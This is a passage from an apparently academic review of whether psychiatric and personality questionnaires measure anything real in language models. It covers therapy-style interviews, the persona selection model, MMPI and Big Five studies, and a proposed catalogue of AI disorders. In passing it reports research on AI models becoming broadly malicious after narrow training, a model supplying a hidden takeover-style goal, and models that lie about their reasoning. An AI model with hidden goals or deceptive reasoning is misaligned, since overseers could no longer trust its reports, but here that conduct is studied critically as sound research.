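Claude repeatedly declined to be the client, turned the conversation to the researchers' own wellbeing, and refused to answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life. Khadangi and colleagues rightly conclude that such stories depend on developers' choices and are not an inevitable product of large models or therapy questions.

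They call the pattern "synthetic psychopathology", meaning distress-like self-descriptions that are structured and stable enough to study clinically, but they do not claim that the other models suffer. They think the pattern goes beyond role-play because the same few episodes came up under very different questions, the stories' themes matched the high scores, each company's model had its own profile, and the story stayed recognisable when the setting or format changed.

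The rival explanation is that someone addressed the models as therapy clients and they wrote what a client would say. A good actor would produce the same results. A consistent childhood story fits this explanation, since novelists also keep a character's childhood consistent from chapter to chapter. The questionnaires came after the therapy and were addressed to the same client, so a match between story and scores shows only that the model stayed in one role. Companies also train their models differently, so one would expect the models to play a client differently.

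### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the fullest statement of the theory behind this rival explanation. They argue that if post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a network has already learned to write, then most of what an AI assistant does can be understood through that character's traits.

Some of the evidence comes from the odd ways training generalises. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. The effect disappears if the training requests openly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then merely obedient. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When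 told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Assistants also sometimes behave like characters from their training text. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In the example closest to the therapy sessions, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal that it must not reveal. The model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training rewarded such a goal. The opening implied a secret, so the model supplied the one that an AI in a story would have. A therapist's question about painful early years similarly implies a painful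 history, and for an AI the obvious candidate is its training.

Researchers also found evidence inside models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. These models had a feature, a recurring pattern of activations, that is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the misconduct more common, and weakening it made the misconduct less common. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

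They recommend human-like reasoning about the Assistant because it helps predict behavior. The network represents what the Assistant wants and believes, as it does for Linda and David in the story about the job, so someone who understands those wants and beliefs can predict what the Assistant will do next. This reasoning does not carry over to the network itself. Because the network generates both Linda and David, it makes no sense to ask whether the network resents David, though one can ask that about Linda.

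Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one experiment, a user's message promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if tails, but stopped before giving the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the network chose the two about equally often across variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

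The theory alone doesn't settle the argument about PsAIch. The distress might belong only to the client character that the therapist's questions prompt the model to play, or it might also belong to the ordinary Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how the latter could happen. If a developer trains a model to deny having emotions, the network may come to represent the Assistant as someone who has emotions and hides them. The Assistant might then reveal them to a sympathetic listener.

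### Experiments to separate the two explanations

In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Khadangi and colleagues added 525 sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which are more informative than the original scores. In 100 of them, the researchers kept the open questions the same and varied the interviewer's manner, then gave the anxiety questionnaire item by item. The mean score was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer, 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with a cognitive therapist, who had the model restate each answer in a more balanced way. In a fourth condition, the researchers invited the model to say so if talk of feelings would mislead, and the score was 0 in all 24 sessions that produced one.

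In every session, the model could name the questionnaire when asked afterwards, so recognition alone can't explain why ChatGPT and Grok scored so low on whole questionnaires in the original study. The fourth version also makes Claude's refusal look less exceptional, since a few words of permission were enough to bring the scores of the other companies' models to zero.

Khadangi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema". They counted themes such as training, constraint, evaluation and shame in the models' answers. When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, the total was 96 per cent of the total in continuous conversations. The themes also appeared when they replaced the therapy with a workplace performance review, and telling the model that its history involved no shame or punishment did not detectably reduce them.

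The fresh conversations count against one version of the role-play explanation, in which a distressed character builds up over a long session. But each one opened with the same instructions about roles, so a model that takes its role from the opening message would behave the same way in all of them. The performance review is also weak evidence, because an AI asked about its strengths and limits will naturally mention its training and constraints, which is an accurate description of a language model.

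The researchers also separated emotional themes from factual ones. Emotional themes, such as shame and fear of replacement, averaged 1.78 per answer with the warm therapist and 0.27 in the version that permitted disclaimers. Factual themes, such as training and limits, rose from 1.99 to 2.74. The subject matter stays constant, but the distress, which is what "psychopathology" refers to, depends on the interviewer. The researchers summarize ten tests and mark nine as consistent with a stable schema, but none as inconsistent with role-play.

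A better test would keep the same therapist but assign the model different identities, which Khadangi and colleagues list among their next steps. The warm therapist could interview Gemini 25 times under each of three identities: itself, an invented assistant with patient developers and a secure future, and a contented schoolteacher. If Gemini is playing whatever client it is addressed as, only the sessions under its own name should produce high anxiety scores. If its distress is a stable property of the model, some of it should also appear in the other two roles. The teacher, for example, would dread errors and replacement even though nothing in the teacher's life explains the fear.

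*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) includes a condition similar to the schoolteacher one, but without the therapist. Four models each answered an eating disorder questionnaire 50 times as a healthy 25-year-old woman, and averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. When no character was specified, the scores covered the whole scale. The models could easily answer as a healthy person when told to, but without an assigned character there was apparently no stable respondent for the questionnaire to measure.

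The other half of the test is to check Gemini's behavior outside therapy. In a therapy session, Gemini wrote, "I would rather be useless than wrong." Researchers could give Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT the same few hundred ordinary questions in new conversations and count how often each declines to answer one it can answer correctly. If Gemini declines no more often than the others, the fear of error it described was just part of the story it produced in therapy.

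### MindShift and the inventory with built-in checks

A questionnaire designed to detect dishonest or careless respondents might seem to avoid some of these problems. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, has 567 short true-or-false statements, many with a purpose that is hard to guess. Some of its scales check whether the answers can be trusted. One counts answers that hardly anyone gives, another flags people who admit to too little, and two more detect contradictory answers to pairs of statements.

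*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) gave the second edition of the MMPI to a wide range of models. Each message described a character in a few everyday sentences (for example, a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising) and asked whether that character had marked a given statement true or false. Some descriptions also included a psychological bias, such as being troubled by compulsive counting. The researchers combined 100 characters with 15 traits and three strengths of bias, so each model completed 4,500 tests.

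Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, so the researchers excluded it. For most of the other models, answers to the items on each scale were about as consistent with one another as people's answers are. That consistency broke down, as it should, when a model often contradicted itself.

Vasiliuk and colleagues tested the validity of the MMPI by adding a bias and checking whether the scores moved in the expected direction. In large models trained to follow instructions, strong biases raised the matching score in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and opposite biases lowered it in 95 to 97 per cent. The researchers concluded that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models.

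The result is better evidence that the models follow instructions. If a psychologist tells a healthy volunteer to answer as a depressed person would, the volunteer's depression score will go up. Clinicians call this faking, and the MMPI includes checks partly to catch it. The higher score shows that the volunteer knows what depression looks like, but it isn't evidence that the scale measures the volunteer's own mood.

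Borsboom and colleagues define validity causally, and in this experiment the description in the prompt caused the scores to vary. At most, then, the experiment shows that the MMPI can measure the character described in the context window. Vasiliuk and colleagues also use their results to rank models by how accurately they take on the assigned traits, which is useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can keep to a role. But this use conflicts with using the results to validate the test. When a model's score doesn't change, the test may be invalid for that model or the model may be bad at playing the role, and the same data can't show which.

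The accuracy figure also covers only the scale that matches the bias. A depressed character should score higher on depression without scoring much higher on traits such as cynicism. A test whose scales all rise together would be perfectly accurate by this measure, even though it could not distinguish one trait from another.

To test whether the MMPI measures a model's traits, researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed and change the model, for example by training it further or steering its activations towards a trait. They would then check whether the score on the scale for that trait changed, and whether the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks changed with it.

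Vasiliuk and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. Models with higher defensiveness scores wrote longer answers to general knowledge and reasoning questions (correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two benchmarks). On one of the benchmarks, models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the wording went from polite to rude (correlation of 0.78). The reported p-values imply that these comparisons included only about eleven models, and the researchers had 18 scales in which to find correlations. The correlations may be real, but the human names of the scales do little to explain them. In people, defensiveness means admitting to few faults, and it is hard to see why that would make anyone write longer answers.

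### Why a cut-off needs patients

Clinicians set a questionnaire's cut-off by giving it to many people, diagnosing the same people independently, and finding the score that best separates those with the disorder from those without. In the study that introduced the GAD-7, 89 per cent of the patients whom an interviewer had diagnosed with generalised anxiety disorder scored 10 or more, as did 18 per cent of the other patients.

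Even then, what a score means depends on how common the disorder is among the people tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have it. The cut-off flags 89 of them and 162 of the other 900, so about 35 per cent of those flagged are ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 have it, the cut-off flags about 9 of them and 178 others, so only about 5 per cent of those flagged are ill. Nobody can do this calculation for chatbots, because there is no independent way to sort them into anxious and not anxious.

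Khadangi and colleagues accept this in principle and ask readers to treat human cut-offs as a metaphor. But some of the questionnaires are odd ones to give a model. Gemini scored 22 out of 30 on a depression scale for women who have recently given birth, and 24 out of 30 on one for the elderly. The anxiety questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, which a model in a new conversation has not had. The practice continues in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gives models depression, anxiety and personality questionnaires in established Russian versions. The evidence that these versions are valid comes from Russian-speaking people.

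Vasiliuk and colleagues replaced human norms with norms calculated from models. They converted each raw score *x* to

T = 50 + 10 × (*x* − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken from the pooled answers of 41 models. On this scale, 70 means two standard deviations above the average. This is an improvement, because it compares like with like. But it shows only how unusual a score is, and the pool included tests in which the researchers had told the models to be depressed or fearful. Whether a score of 70 is a bad sign depends on what high-scoring models go on to do, and no one has yet followed them to find out.

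### Robins and Guze's criteria and a catalogue of AI disorders

Psychiatrists have long worried about diagnoses that rest on description alone. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Robins and Guze set out five kinds of work that a diagnosis needs: a clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. From follow-up and family studies of patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, they concluded that those who recovered well had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

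Many human diagnoses fall short of this standard. According to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, no laboratory finding is specific to any psychiatric disorder, patients commonly meet the criteria for several disorders at once, and a person's diagnosis may change from depression to bipolar disorder or schizophrenia over the years. Rodríguez Puente (2026) explains in *The DSM validation method and its decision points* that Robins and Guze expected psychiatrists to revise diagnostic categories repeatedly when the evidence did not support them.

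In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) propose a catalogue of 32 disorders for diagnosing AI. They compiled it from research on AI failures and published incidents, and modelled its structure on human psychiatry. "Synthetic Confabulation" is their name for hallucination, "Parasitic Hyperempathy" means putting a user's feelings before the facts, and "Übermenschal Ascendancy" is the stage at which an AI discards human values as obsolete. They stress that the psychiatric language is an analogy and that the categories still need extensive testing.

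The catalogue does best on clinical description, but even there the evidence is weaker than it looks. Twelve volunteers read 20 short accounts of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average they agreed with the most popular choice 83.8 per cent of the time, and two of the experts reached a kappa of 0.70. But the most popular choice was calculated from the volunteers' own answers, so twelve people choosing at random would score about 48 per cent on this measure rather than 33 per cent.

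The wording also helped the volunteers. One account ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options beneath it is described as "Lies about its own reasoning process". Volunteers could agree on an item like this by matching phrases.

Separation from other conditions is the weakest point. Watson and Hessami define a disorder as a persistent pattern that goes beyond isolated errors and simple bugs. Yet the incidents in their study include a caching fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The volunteers could not answer that nothing was wrong with the AI, or that no AI was involved.

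Follow-up is largely missing, since a news story about one mistranslated greeting can't show that a pattern persists. But researchers can run the same version of a model through a thousand conversations in an afternoon, then retrain it and see whether the problem returns. A small trial of this kind tested the synthetic psychopathology reported in PsAIch, and the symptoms disappeared when the interviewer became less warm.

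The closest equivalent to a family study would compare models descended from the same network. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that related models tend to give similar MMPI profiles, and that post-training moves a model's profile away from those of relatives that haven't had it. These findings suggest that response patterns run in families, but no one has shown that any of the 32 disorders does, which validation would require.

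Laboratory studies could work better for models than for patients. Marks and colleagues describe a feature that researchers could strengthen or weaken to change how malicious a model was. This is closer to a laboratory test than anything psychiatrists have for schizophrenia. Watson and Hessami recommend interpretability as a diagnostic tool, but they built their categories from incidents and theory, without internal measurements of this kind.

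A shared vocabulary of diagnoses may help engineers report problems even if some of the categories turn out not to exist. But Watson and Hessami also want each diagnosis to guide the repair, which requires it to identify the cause correctly. One diagnosis offered for Knight Capital was "Inverse Reward Internalization", the systematic pursuit of the opposite of one's goals. An engineer who relied on it would have looked for a badly learned goal, but the trading program had no learned goals.

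## Big Five personality tests: the case for them and the search for the five factors

A personality questionnaire only describes how someone differs from other people, so unlike a clinical questionnaire, it needs no patients and no cut-off. That might make it easier to transfer to language models. Researchers usually choose one that measures the Big Five traits.

### Where the five traits come from

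In the 1800s Francis Galton supposed that any society will have words for the differences between people that matter to it. Psychologists later asked many people to rate themselves or others on such words, and used a statistical method called factor analysis to see which ratings went together. Suppose a thousand people say how well five descriptions fit them, and their answers correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

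| | Talkative | Sociable | Assertive | Worries a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 0.56 | | | |
| Assertive | 0.48 | 0.42 | | |
| Worries a lot | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.10 | |
| Easily nervous | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.56 |

The first three descriptions go together, and so do the last two, but the two groups have little to do with each other. Factor analysis explains this by supposing that an unobserved quantity, the factor, contributes to several answers at once:

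answer = loading × factor + everything else.

The correlation between two items on the same factor is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for talkative, sociable and assertive give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, as in the table. The analyst reads the three items and names the factor "extraversion". The other two items suggest a second factor, neuroticism. When psychologists analysed hundreds of words across many samples of people, they kept finding about five factors.

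A factor therefore describes how the members of a population differ. If all thousand people were equally talkative, there would be no correlations to calculate and no extraversion factor, even if they all talked a great deal. One person's answers on one occasion contain no factors.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability for a questionnaire, uses the same correlations. For a scale of *k* items,

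alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

When the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the items' variances, and alpha approaches 1. If each of the three extraversion items has a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 3 + 2 × (0.56 + 0.48 + 0.42) = 5.92, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3 / 5.92), or 0.74. Psychologists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.70.

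A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale's items all measure the same thing. A 60-item scale with 30 items about talkativeness and 30 about tidiness would have an alpha of 0.94 if items correlated at 0.40 within each half and not at all between the halves.

### The favourable case

The fullest case for giving these tests to models comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Some were base models, which have had only pre-training, and the others had also been trained to follow instructions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

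Their main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. A second, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, comes from the tradition of studying trait words. They added 11 scales for characteristics that correlate with the Big Five in people, such as aggression and creativity.

Each prompt contained one questionnaire item, so a model's earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompt first told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a mother who lives by a lake and owns an upholstery shop. There were 50 of these short biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which made 1,250 combinations. Every model answered every questionnaire under each combination, so Serapio-García and colleagues could treat the combinations as respondents and correlate their scores across tests.

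A test has convergent validity if it agrees with another test of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it agrees much less with tests of other traits. The researchers wanted correlations between matching scales to average at least 0.60 and to exceed those between non-matching scales by an average of at least 0.40.

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same trait, two tests | Different traits |
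|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The base models fail completely, whatever their size. Among models that follow instructions, the larger ones do better, and the best have higher alphas than most human samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo misses the gap required in the last column because its scores on different traits rise and fall together, even though its two tests agree well on each trait.

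To test criterion validity, the researchers checked whether the traits correlated with the same things as they do in people, in whom extraversion goes with positive emotion, agreeableness with less aggression, and openness with creativity. The larger instruction-following models mostly reproduced these patterns. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. But all of these criteria were measured by other questionnaires, which the same model answered under the same biographies.

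Serapio-García and colleagues added a writing task to address this problem. They first showed that they could set a trait through the prompt, using 104 adjectives at nine levels, from "extremely" silent, timid and so on to "extremely" talkative and bold. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire score. Moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, but shifted Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78.

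Four models then wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 descriptions, and software estimated personality from the updates. Questionnaire scores and text estimates correlated 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people.

### Whose personality varied?

All the variation within a model came from its prompts, so the objection to the MMPI study with assigned characters applies here too. One good actor who played 50 characters, 25 times each, would also produce scores with excellent reliability, convergent validity and criterion validity, but no one could infer anything about the actor's own temperament from them.

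Some of the biographies come close to stating the answers. One character says, "I've depression and anxiety so I don't really go out a lot." Another is very shy and has trouble getting along with family, and another is "a happy person". A model that understands these sentences will give the first character high neuroticism scores on both questionnaires and a high negative emotion score on a third questionnaire.

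This also explains why base models did so badly. They had not learned to follow instructions, so they didn't stay in character. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest something similar, that whatever makes a model good at following instructions and understanding language also helps it emulate human traits.

The number of respondents is also smaller than it looks. If the 50 biographies are the real sample, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. That is still very strong, but weaker correlations are less certain. The researchers treat criterion correlations above 0.09 as highly significant, but with 50 respondents anything below about 0.28 could easily be chance.

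The writing task has the same limitation. A prompt that calls a character extremely talkative and energetic affects both the questionnaire and the updates, so the two should agree. Comparing the correlation of 0.67 with the human figure of 0.38 is also unfair, because ordinary social media users aren't instructed to be extremely extraverted, and including extreme cases makes correlations larger.

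A model's default disposition might still show in its average score across all the characters, just as some actors play every part a little gentler than it was written. On the Big Five Inventory, median agreeableness rose from 3.33 in the smallest Flan-PaLM to 3.89 in the largest. But the validity tests used differences between characters, not these averages, so they don't support calling the largest model more agreeable by nature.

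The paper's claim survives these criticisms if read narrowly. It calls the traits "synthetic", and its abstract limits the finding to some models "under specific prompting configurations". In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García calls it "a loaded question" whether models have a personality, and warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively. The method suits a company that has written a prompt for a patient, cheerful tutor and wants to know whether the model can stay in that character. The paper also proposes using the tests to predict toxic behaviour before a model's release, but that would need a different kind of evidence for a model that hasn't been prompted to play a character.

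Two later studies support the comparison with an actor. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them role-play those people on nine other scales. The correlations between scales closely followed the human pattern. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models received 272 people's answers to one scale and predicted the same people's answers to six more. The predicted correlations were stronger than the real ones, even after a correction for measurement error. Models apparently capture which traits go together in people but portray those people as more consistent than they are.

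### Looking for five factors within a model

A test can have a high alpha and agree well with another test even when the assumed number of factors is wrong, so the structure needs a separate check. Serapio-García and colleagues thought ordinary factor analysis was inappropriate for their data, partly because the same 50 biographies recurred throughout, but they tried an exploratory version "with great caution", setting the number of factors to five. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, more than 72 per cent of the items fell under the same factor as they do in people, compared with fewer than 45 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

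In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023, published in conference proceedings in 2025), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues mainly asked whether models' answers show the five-factor structure. They gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with each model playing 100 characters. In human data, the items group clearly into five factors, with reverse-keyed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the models reproduced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

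Sühr and colleagues also measured how well a five-factor model reproduces the correlations, using the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum. When the models could see their earlier answers, Llama 2 had an excellent average alpha of 0.94 but a fit of only 0.32. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.92 and a fit of 0.58. The scale with 30 items on talkativeness and 30 on tidiness shows how a high alpha can occur with a poor fit. They conclude that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability unless the factor model fits.

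People's answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short of the standard for fitting the textbook structure, reaching just 0.71. When the researchers tested each trait separately, GPT-4 fitted about as well as people did (0.78 against 0.79). A hundred characters is also a small sample for 60 items. Still, the evidence that the structure differs from the human one is good.

The choice of characters also matters, because five factors can appear only if the characters differ in five ways. A description such as "I love to hike" reveals little about whether someone pays bills on time. When models work from real people's Big Five answers, they reproduce much of the human pattern, but that doesn't guarantee they make the right distinctions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as substitutes for people in workplace surveys and found that, on average, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales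 within a questionnaire overlapped too much to count as separate.

In an older study that used no characters, Peereboom and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and to three GPT models, about 400 times per model. They varied only the temperature, which sets how much chance there is in the model's choice of words. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, one questionnaire had no usable structure, and the other yielded mostly arbitrary factors, including one that consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

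GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on average than people on "sadistic cruelty", but this is not a sign that the model is cruel, because its cruelty scores rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40). In people, the correlation was −0.33.

Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in these models at all, but their design can't establish that. If one cheerful woman filled in a questionnaire 400 times, her answers would differ only because of slips and second thoughts. A factor analysis of those differences would find nothing like extraversion, even though she is cheerful. Peereboom and colleagues concede that a model may be more like one person than a population.

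### Comparing models with one another

The Big Five describe how people differ from one another. The nearest equivalent for language models is a study that treats each model as one respondent and assigns it no character. The largest so far is *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which covers 244 models from 49 families.

The researchers first asked whether the questionnaire items make sense for a language model. The original items from five Big Five questionnaires failed this content check, but items rewritten for models could pass. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or higher.

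In people, lasting differences account for most of the variance in a Big Five score, roughly 76 to 84 per cent if one goes by the eight-week reliability of the Big Five Inventory-2. The comparison is loose, because a total variance can include differences between traits or wordings as well as noise. Even if the other 97 per cent were pure noise, averaging 100 administrations would raise the reliability of a model's score to

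100 × 0.03 / (1 + 99 × 0.03) = 0.76.

Small differences between models could therefore be real and repeatable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also supports this. Nine models took seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Each model had a distinct profile, but the profiles fell within a narrow range. A ranking based on giving each model the test once mostly reflects something other than these differences.

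The merging of the traits is a bigger problem for the Big Five. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share 85 per cent of their variance, so giving a model a separate score for each reports nearly the same information twice.

Post-training is a plausible explanation. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-following versions of the same models and found that training had moved the scores towards socially desirable traits. High scores are obviously desirable on four of the five traits, and low scores are on neuroticism, so if training pushes some models further than others, all the scores will shift together. Mixing base and trained models in one sample would strengthen the effect, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a group that includes both toddlers and adults. A useful further test would be to look for the five factors among post-trained models only. Response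 bias may also contribute, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) traces most of the differences among 56 models to it.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of what models have in common, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, emotion, values and well-being, one item at a time and without saying who was answering. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the combinations of scores that varied most across models. The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second 12.0 per cent. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at above 0.50 in absolute value. These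 included measures of empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and difficulty in regulating emotion (0.93).

Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension", because part of it seems to be how readily a model claims human experience. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement between models shrank most on certain items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that emphasised these items correlated 0.86 with the component.

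Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated the items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component and socially desirable items negatively, and desirability had the stronger association. Together, six rated properties explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly individual items were related to the component.

The 47.1 per cent is compatible with Zierahn's 3 per cent because the two figures measure different things. Zierahn and colleagues measured how large the differences between models are compared with all the variation in scores. Plisiecki and colleagues rescaled every questionnaire so that models differed equally on each, then measured how much of that difference follows one pattern, which can be a large share even when the original differences are small.

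The study of 50 models is also weaker evidence against the Big Five than it appears from its main number. It used only one score per questionnaire, so a Big Five test could not have shown five dimensions even if they were there. The study does show that a difference between two models on an empathy scale may have little to do with empathy, because the same difference turns up on scales for mindfulness and emotional control.

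Models from the same company also scored far apart on the component, so the company alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52.

### Six requirements for a personality

Four months before their large study, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) made a more general argument in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They list six characteristics of personality traits in people and conclude from published studies that language models don't fully meet any of them. Some of the six are fairer requirements than others.

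It is reasonable to treat traits as internal factors, because calling a model "agreeable" explains nothing if the word only restates its answers. But the evidence cited is mostly about how consistent the answers are, which can't settle what is inside the network. A disposition can be real even if it was learned from others, as a person's accent is. So the argument that models merely reproduce patterns from their training text doesn't show that they lack dispositions.

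Stability over time means something different for a language model than for a person. A person who is calm in both March and June has stayed calm through three months of experience, but a model whose weights haven't changed has had no experiences in between, so repeating the test mainly measures chance and the effects of wording. It is more interesting to test whether a model's traits stay stable during long conversations and across successive releases. Zierahn and colleagues rightly complain that studies claiming stability seldom report a retest coefficient.

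It is fair to require that a trait stay consistent across situations, except when the model has been asked to play another character. If a model's score changes because someone relabelled the answer options, the score did not measure a trait. But many of the cited studies show that models take on a personality when told to, and this doesn't count against a trait, just as playing Lady Macbeth doesn't count against an actress's own agreeableness.

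Zierahn and colleagues also require that individuals differ, and they find that models mostly give the same socially desirable profile. This is a serious problem for comparing models by their Big Five scores, but it doesn't count against the claim that models have dispositions. A shared disposition can still predict behavior, just as the brittleness of all window glass predicts what happens when a ball hits a window. If every assistant tends to give in to an angry user, that is worth knowing, even though no questionnaire could use the tendency to tell them apart.

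The requirement that traits predict behaviour is the fairest of the six, and the reviewed evidence on it is mixed. Traits that researchers induce through a prompt often carry over to other tasks, but models' default self-descriptions often don't predict their behaviour.

Finally, traits should summarise behaviour in terms that suit the subject. "I leave my belongings around" doesn't suit a language model. The July study weakens this objection because rewritten items could pass the content check, but the five factors still did not appear.

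### Could models have a personality of another kind?

A defender of personality tests might accept all of this and reply that models have a personality with a different structure. Nothing in the evidence rules that out, since a model could fail to match the human pattern and still have a personality. Sühr and colleagues say that a model may have some trait worth calling personality, and Zierahn and colleagues suggest candidates, such as how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts to a user. Psychologists also have reasons to be cautious about the five factors in humans. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) complains that psychologists tend to treat the structures they find as real things without asking how useful they are.

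But the reply undermines the scores it was meant to defend. If models differ along other dimensions, a score such as "agreeableness 4.2" combines items that don't belong together in models, and comparing it with a human average has no clear meaning. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues state the practical conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*.

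According to *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a short Big Five questionnaire produced no interpretable factors when researchers used it to assess conversational agents, and seven of its items loaded on no factor. A questionnaire designed for artificial personality worked better. The Pinocchio dimension is another candidate for a trait that separates models, though so far it describes only how they fill in questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) derived new constructs from 25 models' answers to 300 items, but the resulting instrument did not predict the models' behavior.

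Researchers looking for a new structure must also define the population. Personality researchers can sample strangers, whose answers are independent. Models come in families that share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so 244 models from 49 families provide fewer than 244 independent cases. Developers also replace models every few months, and factors found in this year's models might reflect post-training methods that are popular only for now. Researchers could derive the factors from some families, test them on the families they left out, and repeat the test on the next generation. If the same factors reappeared and predicted how the new models behaved at work, researchers would have good reason to give them their own names.

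## Fifty-six models and the tendency to agree: scores that do not come from a trait

Two models can get different scores on a neuroticism scale without differing in anything like neuroticism, because one of them may pick higher numbers regardless of the item. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from such habits, and concluded that most of it does.

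### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

In a neuroticism questionnaire, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

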